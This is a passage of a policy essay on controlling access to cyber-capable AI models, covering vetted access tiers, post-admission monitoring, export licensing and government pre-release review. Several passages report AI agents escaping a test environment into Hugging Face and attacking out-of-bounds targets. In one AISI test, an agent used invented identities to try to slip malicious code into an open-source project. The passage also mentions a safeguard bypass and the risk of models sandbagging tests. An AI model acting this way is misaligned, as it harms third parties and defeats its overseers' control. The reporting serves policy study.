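Anthropic has moved towards wider access. In October it extended its verification programme, which already covered its Opus and Sonnet models, to Mythos models and added the three tiers described in the previous section. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly and employs at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a client reference or a recent document from its work, such as a redacted test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

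Besides doubts about identity, Anthropic's reasons for refusing an applicant include the legal environment the organisation works in, the risk that somebody could divert the model's capabilities, and the risk that a government could compel access. The company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, which gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails. Google gave Argon to such defenders first when it launched the model in September (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*). By the autumn, all three companies were combining identity checks with some form of staged release. They differed mainly in how many people they admitted at each stage and how much those people could do.

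### What a good check still gets wrong

Even a fairly accurate check can let some attackers in and, because attackers are rare among applicants, refuse many honest people. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If the checks stop 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuse 5% of the rest, they let in 10 attackers and refuse 4,995 honest people.

| | Malicious | Genuine |
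|---|---|---|
| **Applied** | 100 | 99,900 |
| **Refused** | 90 | 4,995 |
| **Admitted** | 10 | 94,905 |

Ten malicious users pass the check, about one in every 9,500 people admitted. The check also wrongly refuses 4,995 genuine users, who make up about 98% of all refusals.

Whether this is a good result depends on what ten attackers could do with the model. If each could rob a few more companies than before, the benefit of equipping almost 95,000 defenders might well outweigh the harm. But ten attackers would be too many if even one could shut down a power grid. This is a good reason to have tiers of access, with looser checks for malware analysis and stricter ones for attacks on critical systems.

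Anthropic lets people reapply after a refusal. If everyone refused in the example tried once more with the same odds, the number of genuine users shut out would fall to about 250, but the number of malicious users admitted would rise to 19. In practice, the odds would probably differ on a second attempt, because a reviewer who remembers a forged document will look harder the next time, and an honest researcher who lacks a certificate will probably still lack it a week later.

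### Monitoring after admission

A provider can also monitor users after granting them access. Suppose monitoring catches eight of the original ten attackers before they do serious damage, and wrongly flags one genuine user in a thousand. Staff would have to review about 103 accounts, which is far easier than investigating 100,000 applicants in depth.

As in banking, the provider can compare the customer's behaviour with the declared purpose. If an account approved for malware analysis starts probing a water company's servers, staff have a reason to step in. Identity checks also make bans harder to evade, because an attacker who could otherwise open a new account in minutes needs another identity. OpenAI also makes users sign legal statements about their work, so an attacker who lies leaves evidence under a verified name.

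OpenAI tightened these controls for GPT-6 Cyber, which by default accepts API requests only from approved networks. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that the model also checks in with OpenAI more often when someone asks for high-risk actions.

Some monitoring has to cover the model itself, because an honest user can still lose control of it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code, though no outside user had asked them to. OpenAI later built a test that surrounds an assigned target with other services that are easy to break into. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something out of bounds in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. With extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in bounds every time. The improvement is large and did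 not come from identity checks, though the test was OpenAI's own.

Monitoring works only where the provider can see how its model is used. Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider keeps no record of their requests. Others reach the model through another company's platform, so the provider may know little about the end user. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models in both cases.

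Products built on the models create a similar gap. In June, OpenAI barred approved customers from giving anyone else access. Two months later, it let companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build the models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). This brings the models to many more defenders, including some who would never apply for access, but OpenAI has to rely on its partners to check the final users. Anthropic approves each such product or service separately. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model, so a customer might receive a report on flaws in its systems but cannot tell the model what to attack.

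### Attackers with real credentials

Better account security makes stolen logins less useful. Since September, OpenAI has required every individual in Daybreak to use a hardware security key, a small device that a thief would need as well as the password. Anthropic requires applicants for its higher tiers to confirm that staff work on devices the organisation controls. But these measures help little if the account's owner is complicit. Someone can pass the check with their own passport and then run requests for a friend or a paying gang, just as launderers pay people to open bank accounts for them. The provider would have to detect this from the pattern of use.

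State intelligence agencies are harder to screen out. An agency could register a real security company, hire certified testers and let it do honest work for a year, or it could order an existing firm to share its access. In either case, every document would be genuine. Anthropic asks applicants about compelled access and government customers to address this risk, but the answers depend partly on what the applicant is willing to reveal.

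Supporters of wide access can reply that state services already have skilled staff and their own tools, so a verified account may help them less than it would help a criminal. Using the account would also expose some of their activity to an American company. This reply is reasonable for the lower tiers but weaker for a model like GPT-6 Cyber, which found hundreds of new flaws in software that experts had been studying for years.

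Insiders also pass every check, and Anthropic's limits on the number of users help only a little. In the higher tiers on its developer platform, every administrator counts towards the limit, and a customer that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

### Defenders without the right papers

The checks are easiest for established companies to pass. An independent researcher may have spent years finding serious flaws but have no employer, certificate or accredited firm to list on an application. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for its lowest tier, so a freelance researcher who writes exploits for a living cannot get Red Team Access without an organisation. OpenAI lets individuals apply for both of its tiers.

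O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access mainly protects companies that can afford it, while the open-source projects they depend on lack the budget for it. The maintainers of those projects may then receive many vulnerability reports from better-equipped finders.

OpenAI's answer is to pay for some of the access and help with repairs. In *Daybreak*, the company promises $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Its Patch the Planet project, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, has identified 1,885 possible issues in 65 open-source projects and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. This suggests that direct help can work even for maintainers who never apply. But 65 projects are a tiny fraction of the open-source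 software in use, and somebody still has to fix many of the flaws.

People in poorer countries face extra obstacles. Professional certificates and paid accounts cost more relative to local wages, and a foreign reviewer may find it harder to check a local business register. Anthropic's caution about legal environments could also count against an honest researcher because of what their government might do, which is a legitimate concern but one the researcher can do nothing about. If providers avoid whole countries, as some banks did, defenders there will be left with open-weight models or illegal resellers.

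Supporters can argue that wide access still serves these people better than a list of a few dozen partners would. Developers could also accept other evidence, such as a record of reported flaws or a recommendation from a trusted local security group. Anthropic already allows testing firms to submit a recent public credit for finding a flaw. Accepting the same evidence from individuals would help those with a record, but not beginners.

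### Privacy

Verification gives AI companies sensitive information about people whose work already makes them targets. An applicant may hand over a passport scan and a selfie, and the company may then keep records of the unpatched flaws the applicant is studying. A thief who stole both would know who was working on which flaw.

Users also worry about what else the companies will do with the data. In late October, OpenAI told members that it would use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Some were angry that their work might train a competitor. Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, told CyberScoop that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. If OpenAI keeps to that, it would resolve the complaint about competition, but members still can't opt out of having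 their work used for safety purposes. Providers can't promise complete confidentiality without giving up monitoring, which is one of this approach's main protections.

### Identity, nationality and purpose

Checking someone's identity does not always establish their nationality. Anthropic accepts a driving licence from individual applicants, and many countries issue licences to foreign residents. A company's registration number shows where it is registered, but not its employees' nationalities. This mattered in June, when Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time.

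Purpose is harder to verify than either. Providers mostly rely on what applicants declare, supported by evidence of past work. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This promise is useful, but it doesn't prove that the owners of future targets have agreed.

Providers could ask for stronger proof in some cases. Anthropic already makes applicants who want to link a cloud account run a command that shows they are an administrator. A provider could ask for something similar before its model attacks a live server, and the client could run the command if an outside firm is doing the test. That would not work for software that anyone can download, because researchers and attackers can both look for flaws in a copy on their own computer without permission. They differ in whether they report the flaw or use it,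 and the provider may not see which they do.

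## The case for export licensing by the state

Staged release and identity checks depend on the provider choosing to run them. A developer that puts gaining customers first can skip both, and its more careful rivals cannot stop it. A government can stop it through export licensing, which lets officials refuse permission for a transfer, attach conditions, or prosecute a company that goes ahead anyway. In the United States, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, while a customer who breaks a provider's rules mostly risks losing an account.

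Governments may also know things that providers don't. An intelligence agency may know that a security firm with genuine papers works for a spy service. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a reason of this kind for the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), discussing controls on AI chips, asks whether intelligence agencies are now best placed to make enforcement credible. But outsiders can rarely check decisions based on secret evidence.

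States can also bargain with each other. A buyer who can't get a licence in one country will try another, so controls work better when allies adopt similar ones. A government can offer easier access to allies that do.

Few supporters of export licensing expect it to keep a capability from a rival forever. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said in 2022 that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies should seek even a temporary advantage in powerful AI, partly by blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips.

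The US lead in cyber skill is currently short. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model it had tested for cyber work and about four months behind the US frontier, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). As with staged release, even a delay that short could help defenders, and a government can try to protect a similar lead with each new generation of models. But the gap is weak evidence for the effect of licensing models, since the US had hardly used such licences. Chip controls may explain more of the gap.

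### How US licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department lasting authority over dual-use exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These cover shipments from the US, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. China Trade News (2026) warns Chinese companies that they can therefore have duties under American law even if they are outside the US.

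An exporter works through five questions:

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover almost everything in the US, US-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American technology. They mostly leave out software and technology that anyone can freely obtain because somebody has published it.
2. Does the item have a number on the Commerce Control List? In the number 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Most items without a specific number can go to most places without a licence.
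3. Does that number require a licence for the destination? This depends on why BIS controls the item and on the country.
4. Does a licence exception apply? Exceptions let exporters make certain transfers, often to allies, without applying, as long as they meet the conditions.
5. Who will use the item, and for what? Exporters may need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or have reason to know, that it will go to a banned company or a hostile country's military intelligence service.

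An exporter that needs a licence applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. The agencies are supposed to decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days.

US law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's country, called a "deemed export". The rule exempts permanent residents and people granted asylum, but it covers engineers on work visas, so an employer may need a licence before giving them access to controlled files.

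BIS can also require a licence for particular transfers without using the list, by sending the company an "is-informed letter". In August 2022, it used such letters to restrict Nvidia's and AMD's sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it published general rules about six weeks later. The June letter to Anthropic covered any export, re-export or in-country transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

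### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first put model weights on its export control list in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The AI Diffusion Rule created classification 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's 2023 AI order had used for reporting.

The rule left out published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight ones, since denying someone a model does little good if they can download a better one. It did cover some weights that foreign companies trained abroad on advanced American chips.

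Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025) describes the rule's exceptions for close allies and its 120-day grace period. The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Much of the opposition concerned chips, which the rule also rationed by country. Abandoning the rule also ended its control on model weights before anyone could see how that control worked in practice.

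### One transfer, step by step

Suppose the rule had stayed in force. A developer in California has a closed model that was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and is stronger than any model with published weights. A hospital group in Brazil wants to run it in its own data centre so that patient records never leave the building, and the developer is willing to send a copy of the weights.

The weights were in the US and unpublished, so the regulations covered them. They were above the threshold, so they were classified as 4E091. Brazil was not among the 18 close allies that the rule favoured, so the developer had to apply for a licence. If the customer had been a Japanese hospital group with a data centre in Japan, the developer could probably have used the exception for allies.

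The developer also has to consider who will handle the copy. If it learns that the contractor running the data centre works for Russian military intelligence, it needs a licence even for a much weaker model. If the contractor is honest, BIS might approve the transfer on condition that the weights stay encrypted on named machines. If the hospital group later wants to give a copy to another company in the same city, it could need permission for an in-country transfer.

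After May 2025, the developer could have sent the weights to the honest contractor without a licence, unless it had received an is-informed letter. It could also have kept the weights in California and let the hospital send requests over the internet, although lawyers disagree about whether that counts as an export.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China has its own list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. One part lists technologies that may not leave the country, and a much longer part lists technologies that may leave only under restrictions, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

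On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to this catalogue. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) lists 23 of them under AI in Announcement No. 48, covering large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence), computing clusters and information processing. The others concern biomedicine and solar power.

The draft has two entries on offensive cyber capability. In CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026), a ministry spokesperson says China would prohibit exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. The spokesperson warns that malicious-code technology could help non-state groups attack critical infrastructure or get around national defences. It is less clear whether a general-purpose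 model that is good at finding flaws would count as vulnerability discovery technology. This matters a great deal because the strongest cyber-capable models are general-purpose.

The annex to the announcement sets thresholds for large models. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *No Escape: China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, reports that a model's core technology would be restricted if it meets any one of three tests: at least 10^26 operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), or a place among the world's top ten models. The main entries on models and agents look like this:

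| Technology | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| **AI that generates and mutates malicious code** | Prohibited |
| **AI-assisted vulnerability discovery** | Restricted |
| **Models trained on China's "core data"** | Prohibited |
| **Models trained on China's "important data"** | Restricted |
| **Large models that meet any of the three tests** | Restricted |
| **High-performance agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure** | Prohibited |
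| **Other high-performance agents** | Restricted |

The American rules leave open whether selling remote access to a restricted model, through a programming interface, a website or an app, counts as exporting the model's technology. The ministry would not treat such sales as exports, but it would treat installing the model on a customer's machines abroad as one. A company that puts the model on its own cloud servers overseas could get an automatic licence.

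The draft treats open weights leniently. It excludes technology that is already public, and future open releases would get automatic licences, according to Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026). Beijing had apparently considered going further, as in July RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials were discussing limits that might also cover open-weight models.

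Since 16 October, a company has had to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. This also applies to transfers that were under way on that date. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Each company must decide for itself whether it has to register, and must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected price on the form.

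The registration duty does not seem to have stopped much so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The comment period ended on 15 November, but the ministries do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. The duty lasts until one takes effect.

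### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Neither the EU nor the UK appears to control general-purpose model weights in this way. When the EU updated its list of dual-use items in September 2025, it added advanced computing chips and quantum technology but no entry for weights. The EU and UK can both require a licence for an unlisted item, for example because of its military use, and both control some intrusion software under an international arrangement. A ministry in either place might be able to use such powers against a particular transfer, but developers there do not have to compare every new model with a threshold.

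As a result, allies hope to coordinate but do little of it in practice. A company that was refused a licence in California might find a weaker but still useful model in Europe, and no shared list would prevent the sale.

### Computing power and hacking skill

The United States and China arrived at the same figure of 10^26 operations, but it is a poor direct measure of how much a model can help with hacking. Models from the same family can differ greatly in which cyber requests they refuse, as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber do. Removing a model's refusals also takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it.

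Cyber skill can also grow late in training. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities advanced faster than expected during post-training, when developers refine a model already trained on a huge body of text. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. A regulator who looked only at the amount of computation used in training could easily miss a jump like this.

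The number of parameters is also a poor guide. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below China's size threshold, yet Rong counts it among the world's top ten models.

Supporters can reply that officials need a figure they can check. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will need before it starts, and computing bills are hard to hide. Test scores depend on who runs the test, and a developer could train a model to do badly on it. Yuyuan Tantian defends China's thresholds on similar grounds, arguing that with clear numbers companies don't have to guess what regulators want. A sensible compromise would be to use computation to decide which models officials should test, and to base the licence on the test results.

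China's other tests come closer to measuring ability, but they are also flawed. A place in the top ten depends on the ranking, and a model can drop out when better ones appear, without becoming any less dangerous. The thresholds for agents include breaking a task into at least 20 steps and completing at least 90% of them. Both an attacker running a long operation like The Last Ones and a company automating its accounts would want that ability.

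### Weights that anyone can download

Published weights are the largest gap in both systems. Under the Diffusion Rule, the developer in the example needed permission to send its model to one hospital group in Brazil, but it could have published the weights worldwide without a licence. China's draft would produce a similar result. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 has more than 2 trillion parameters and is closed, so it does not qualify for the public-domain exemption. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are also above that threshold, but Rong expects their open versions to face no real restriction. Someone worried about hacking would want nearly the opposite, since closed models are easier to control.

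Governments have reasons not to restrict the publication of models, since restrictions would burden ordinary research and come too late for models that are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is an obvious one, because chips are physical objects that few companies make, while a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can fit on a portable drive. Even chips are hard to track, though. The Institute for Security and Technology says that the new licence conditions for Nvidia's H200 chips are difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

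### Criminals at home, defenders abroad

Export controls do not stop an American in Ohio from using an American model to rob a company in Texas, or an insider with US citizenship at an approved US firm from misusing it. They can also keep the model from a hospital in Brazil that wants to protect itself, even if the hospital runs the same software as US hospitals and a flaw left unfixed in one country can help attackers everywhere.

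Supporters of export licensing argue that a government has other ways to deal with people at home. Police can search their houses and courts can jail them, but neither can do much about a military hacker in another country. If the main worry is foreign states, it makes sense to concentrate on what crosses the border. The NCSC's figures give this some support, since hostile states were behind most of the attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure. But those states are also the best equipped to get around a licence rule by using front companies or stealing the weights, so the rule needs good intelligence and security to make much difference.

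Exceptions can reduce the harm to foreign defenders. The US Diffusion Rule had one for allies, and China's spokesperson promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. Exceptions based on country still leave out defenders in places that neither the United States nor China favors.

### Slow lists and fast letters

Control lists usually take months to change. Chinese officials began preparing the October draft in the first half of 2026, and the catalogue was apparently still not final in December. Lawyers who took part told Yuyuan Tantian that the authorities had kept adjusting some of the AI entries to keep up with the industry. Over a similar period, Anthropic's public models began to catch up with its restricted ones.

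Governments have faster tools. China's registration duty began on the day it was announced, and an is-informed letter takes effect when the company receives it. These measures are much better suited to a sudden jump in capability, but officials may write them without hearing from the people they affect. A letter also binds only the company that receives it, so a rival with an equally capable model can carry on until it gets one too. China's spokesperson promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue promptly, which would keep restrictions from lasting too long.

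### Licences as bargaining chips

A state can use export controls for purposes other than safety. Rong links China's draft to the case of Manus, an AI company that developed its technology in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April. The duty to register a change to foreign ownership would give them earlier warning of similar deals, but it has little to do with hackers. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also defend the controls as a way to keep core technologies in the country.

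The US faces the same temptation. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing power, and thinks a middle path is more likely. If Washington grants licences in return for trade concessions, it may give up some of the delay that justified the controls. That might occasionally be a good bargain for the country, but a company that has just lost customers to a security rule will find it hard to accept.

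## The case for government review before release

Government review before release is a middle course. The developer would still release its model in stages, but a government body would first test what the model can do and help decide who gets it and when. Unlike export licensing, which controls where a model may go, the review would protect against users at home as well as abroad.

Much of the appeal of government review before release is that it can find problems while they are easier to fix. A developer that learns of a weak safeguard before launch can retrain a classifier or delay the launch by a few weeks without taking away a tool that customers already rely on. If it learns of the weakness after launch, it may have to cut off paying users, as Anthropic had to do in June. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

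As with licensing, officials can draw on secret intelligence, here to judge how much a new model would add to what foreign hackers can already do. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists secure computers and expertise in cyber defence among the government's other advantages. Officials also don't lose sales when a launch is delayed, although they may have political reasons to want a delay.

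### Advice or a veto

People who favour review disagree about what should happen when a test goes badly. In a voluntary system, the developer can release the model anyway, but a statute could let a regulator block the release.

OpenAI wants Congress to require that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluate the most capable models before public release. The requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough staff and equipment. CAISI would recommend fixes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but a government could weaken the system by underfunding CAISI so that it misses its deadlines.

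By September, OpenAI had gone further, supporting mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, set out this position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, but still pointed to the June blueprint as the way to achieve it.

Anthropic argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that when a model poses catastrophic risks, government should have "the legal authority to block or deter its deployment". Its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026), would require large developers to test their models, publish the results and engage an independent evaluator. An agency could intervene if the reports were missing, if the evaluator was biased, unqualified or short of time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek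 fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

This is narrower than requiring a licence for every model. Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, such as making it go to court or forbidding it to act on its own risk assessment. It presents these as options and accepts that lawmakers might start with something lighter.

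### Executive Order 14409

President Trump chose the voluntary version and signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark for cyber skill and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, consults other officials and decides which models are "covered frontier models".
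2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as one.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, officials could have it from 1 September, two months before the public.

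The order's section on these reviews does not authorise anyone to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order. Trump also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate, and to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

Under an earlier draft, from May, the government would have asked for access up to 90 days before release, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). A 90-day review would have used up most of the roughly four-month lead that CAISI later measured over the best Chinese open-weight model. The draft was apparently also voluntary (Reuters, *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review*, 2026), so the main known difference is the length of the review. Officials had argued for weeks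 over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be.

### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

In late June, before the new process existed, two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had already been showing officials the model for about a month.

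On 26 June, around 20 companies got a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol. Accounts of how they were chosen differ. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. That would have given officials a veto over each customer, which goes beyond the joint choice of partners in Trump's order.

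OpenAI complied but argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

*ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider launch of GPT-5.6 after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives. The public got the model on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, which is a modest delay for a model of this strength. However, officials do not seem to have published what they tested or found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer.

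### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline and went over it with a group of companies three days later. They did not publish it, and most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither phrase clearly. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and the developer would have to limit its own employees' access. These restrictions could hinder research at companies that use their unreleased models for it, but would reduce the chances of theft or misuse by staff.

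The framework leaves out open-weight models, for which review before release matters most. Part of the reason is practical. Joseph Hoefer, a policy specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. That doesn't explain why officials also left out American open-weight models, whose developers they could at least ask to submit them for review.

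OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for government review before releasing it in September. In an interview for Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review "productive" and said of taking part, "we of course did it". Selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow within days. Anthropic promised early access, but there seems to be no public account of whether officials reviewed the models that it and OpenAI released in November.

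### Who does the testing

The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, test their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI updated their existing agreements. Under Trump's order, however, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. CAISI's civilian testers may therefore do much of the work without controlling that decision.

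The UK's AISI has no power to stop a release either, but it has had unusually deep access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic gave government researchers models at several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack. The researchers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences. This is some of the best evidence for review before release, because the company could fix the weaknesses before customers or criminals encountered them.

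But developers can withdraw access that they give voluntarily. In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, even though AISI had tested Mythos 5. The company's reasons are unclear. AISI could still test the model after release, but safeguards are easiest to change before then.

Testers with good access can still miss an important flaw. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI and other testers attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's account in Quartz (2026). The bypass that Amazon found nevertheless led to the suspension in June. A bypass can matter without being universal, so the testers' result may have been accurate. But despite the clean review, Anthropic's customers faced the disruption that reviews are supposed to prevent.

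Testing can also cause harm. In July, AISI gave models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards for 122 test runs. In ten runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented identities to win over a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. A government that tests many such models needs very good containment as well as good testers.

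Money is another problem, since Trump's order relies on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is unclear what resources the technical work will have. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

OpenAI proposes making CAISI permanent, with its own funding, faster hiring and access to classified computers. It also wants outside assessors to examine leading developers periodically, including the models they use internally, so that less depends on one hurried test before launch. These changes would help, but a new agency would probably need years to build the skills the leading companies already have.

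### The bills in Congress and the EU's power

The three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They therefore go further than OpenAI's June blueprint.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know what it has to achieve. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see problems long before a launch. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, which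 would be the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, so it may be acting on a model that people already use. It can block EU access to a hosted model, but not to existing copies of an open-weight model.

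| | Who reviews the model | Power over its release |
|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** | Several federal offices, if the developer agrees | None under the order |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | CAISI | Can recommend fixes |
| **Anthropic's framework** | An independent evaluator, overseen by an agency | Can seek a ban for listed failures |
| **FRONTIER Act** | A new regulator | Can block dangerous models |
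| **MONITOR Act** | A new regulator | Must approve advanced models first |
| **SAFE AI Act** | A new regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Can block dangerous models |
| **EU AI Act** | The European Commission | Can restrict market access |

### Secrecy and the large firms

The White House has said little publicly to defend its decision to keep the framework private. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official says that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials have a good reason to hide the benchmark itself, since developers could otherwise game it, but that reason does not apply to the deadlines, the confidentiality duties or the way officials choose partners.

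Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the August briefing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were there, but most smaller and open-source developers were not. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports fears that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models. A small developer may not know whether it could apply for approval. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

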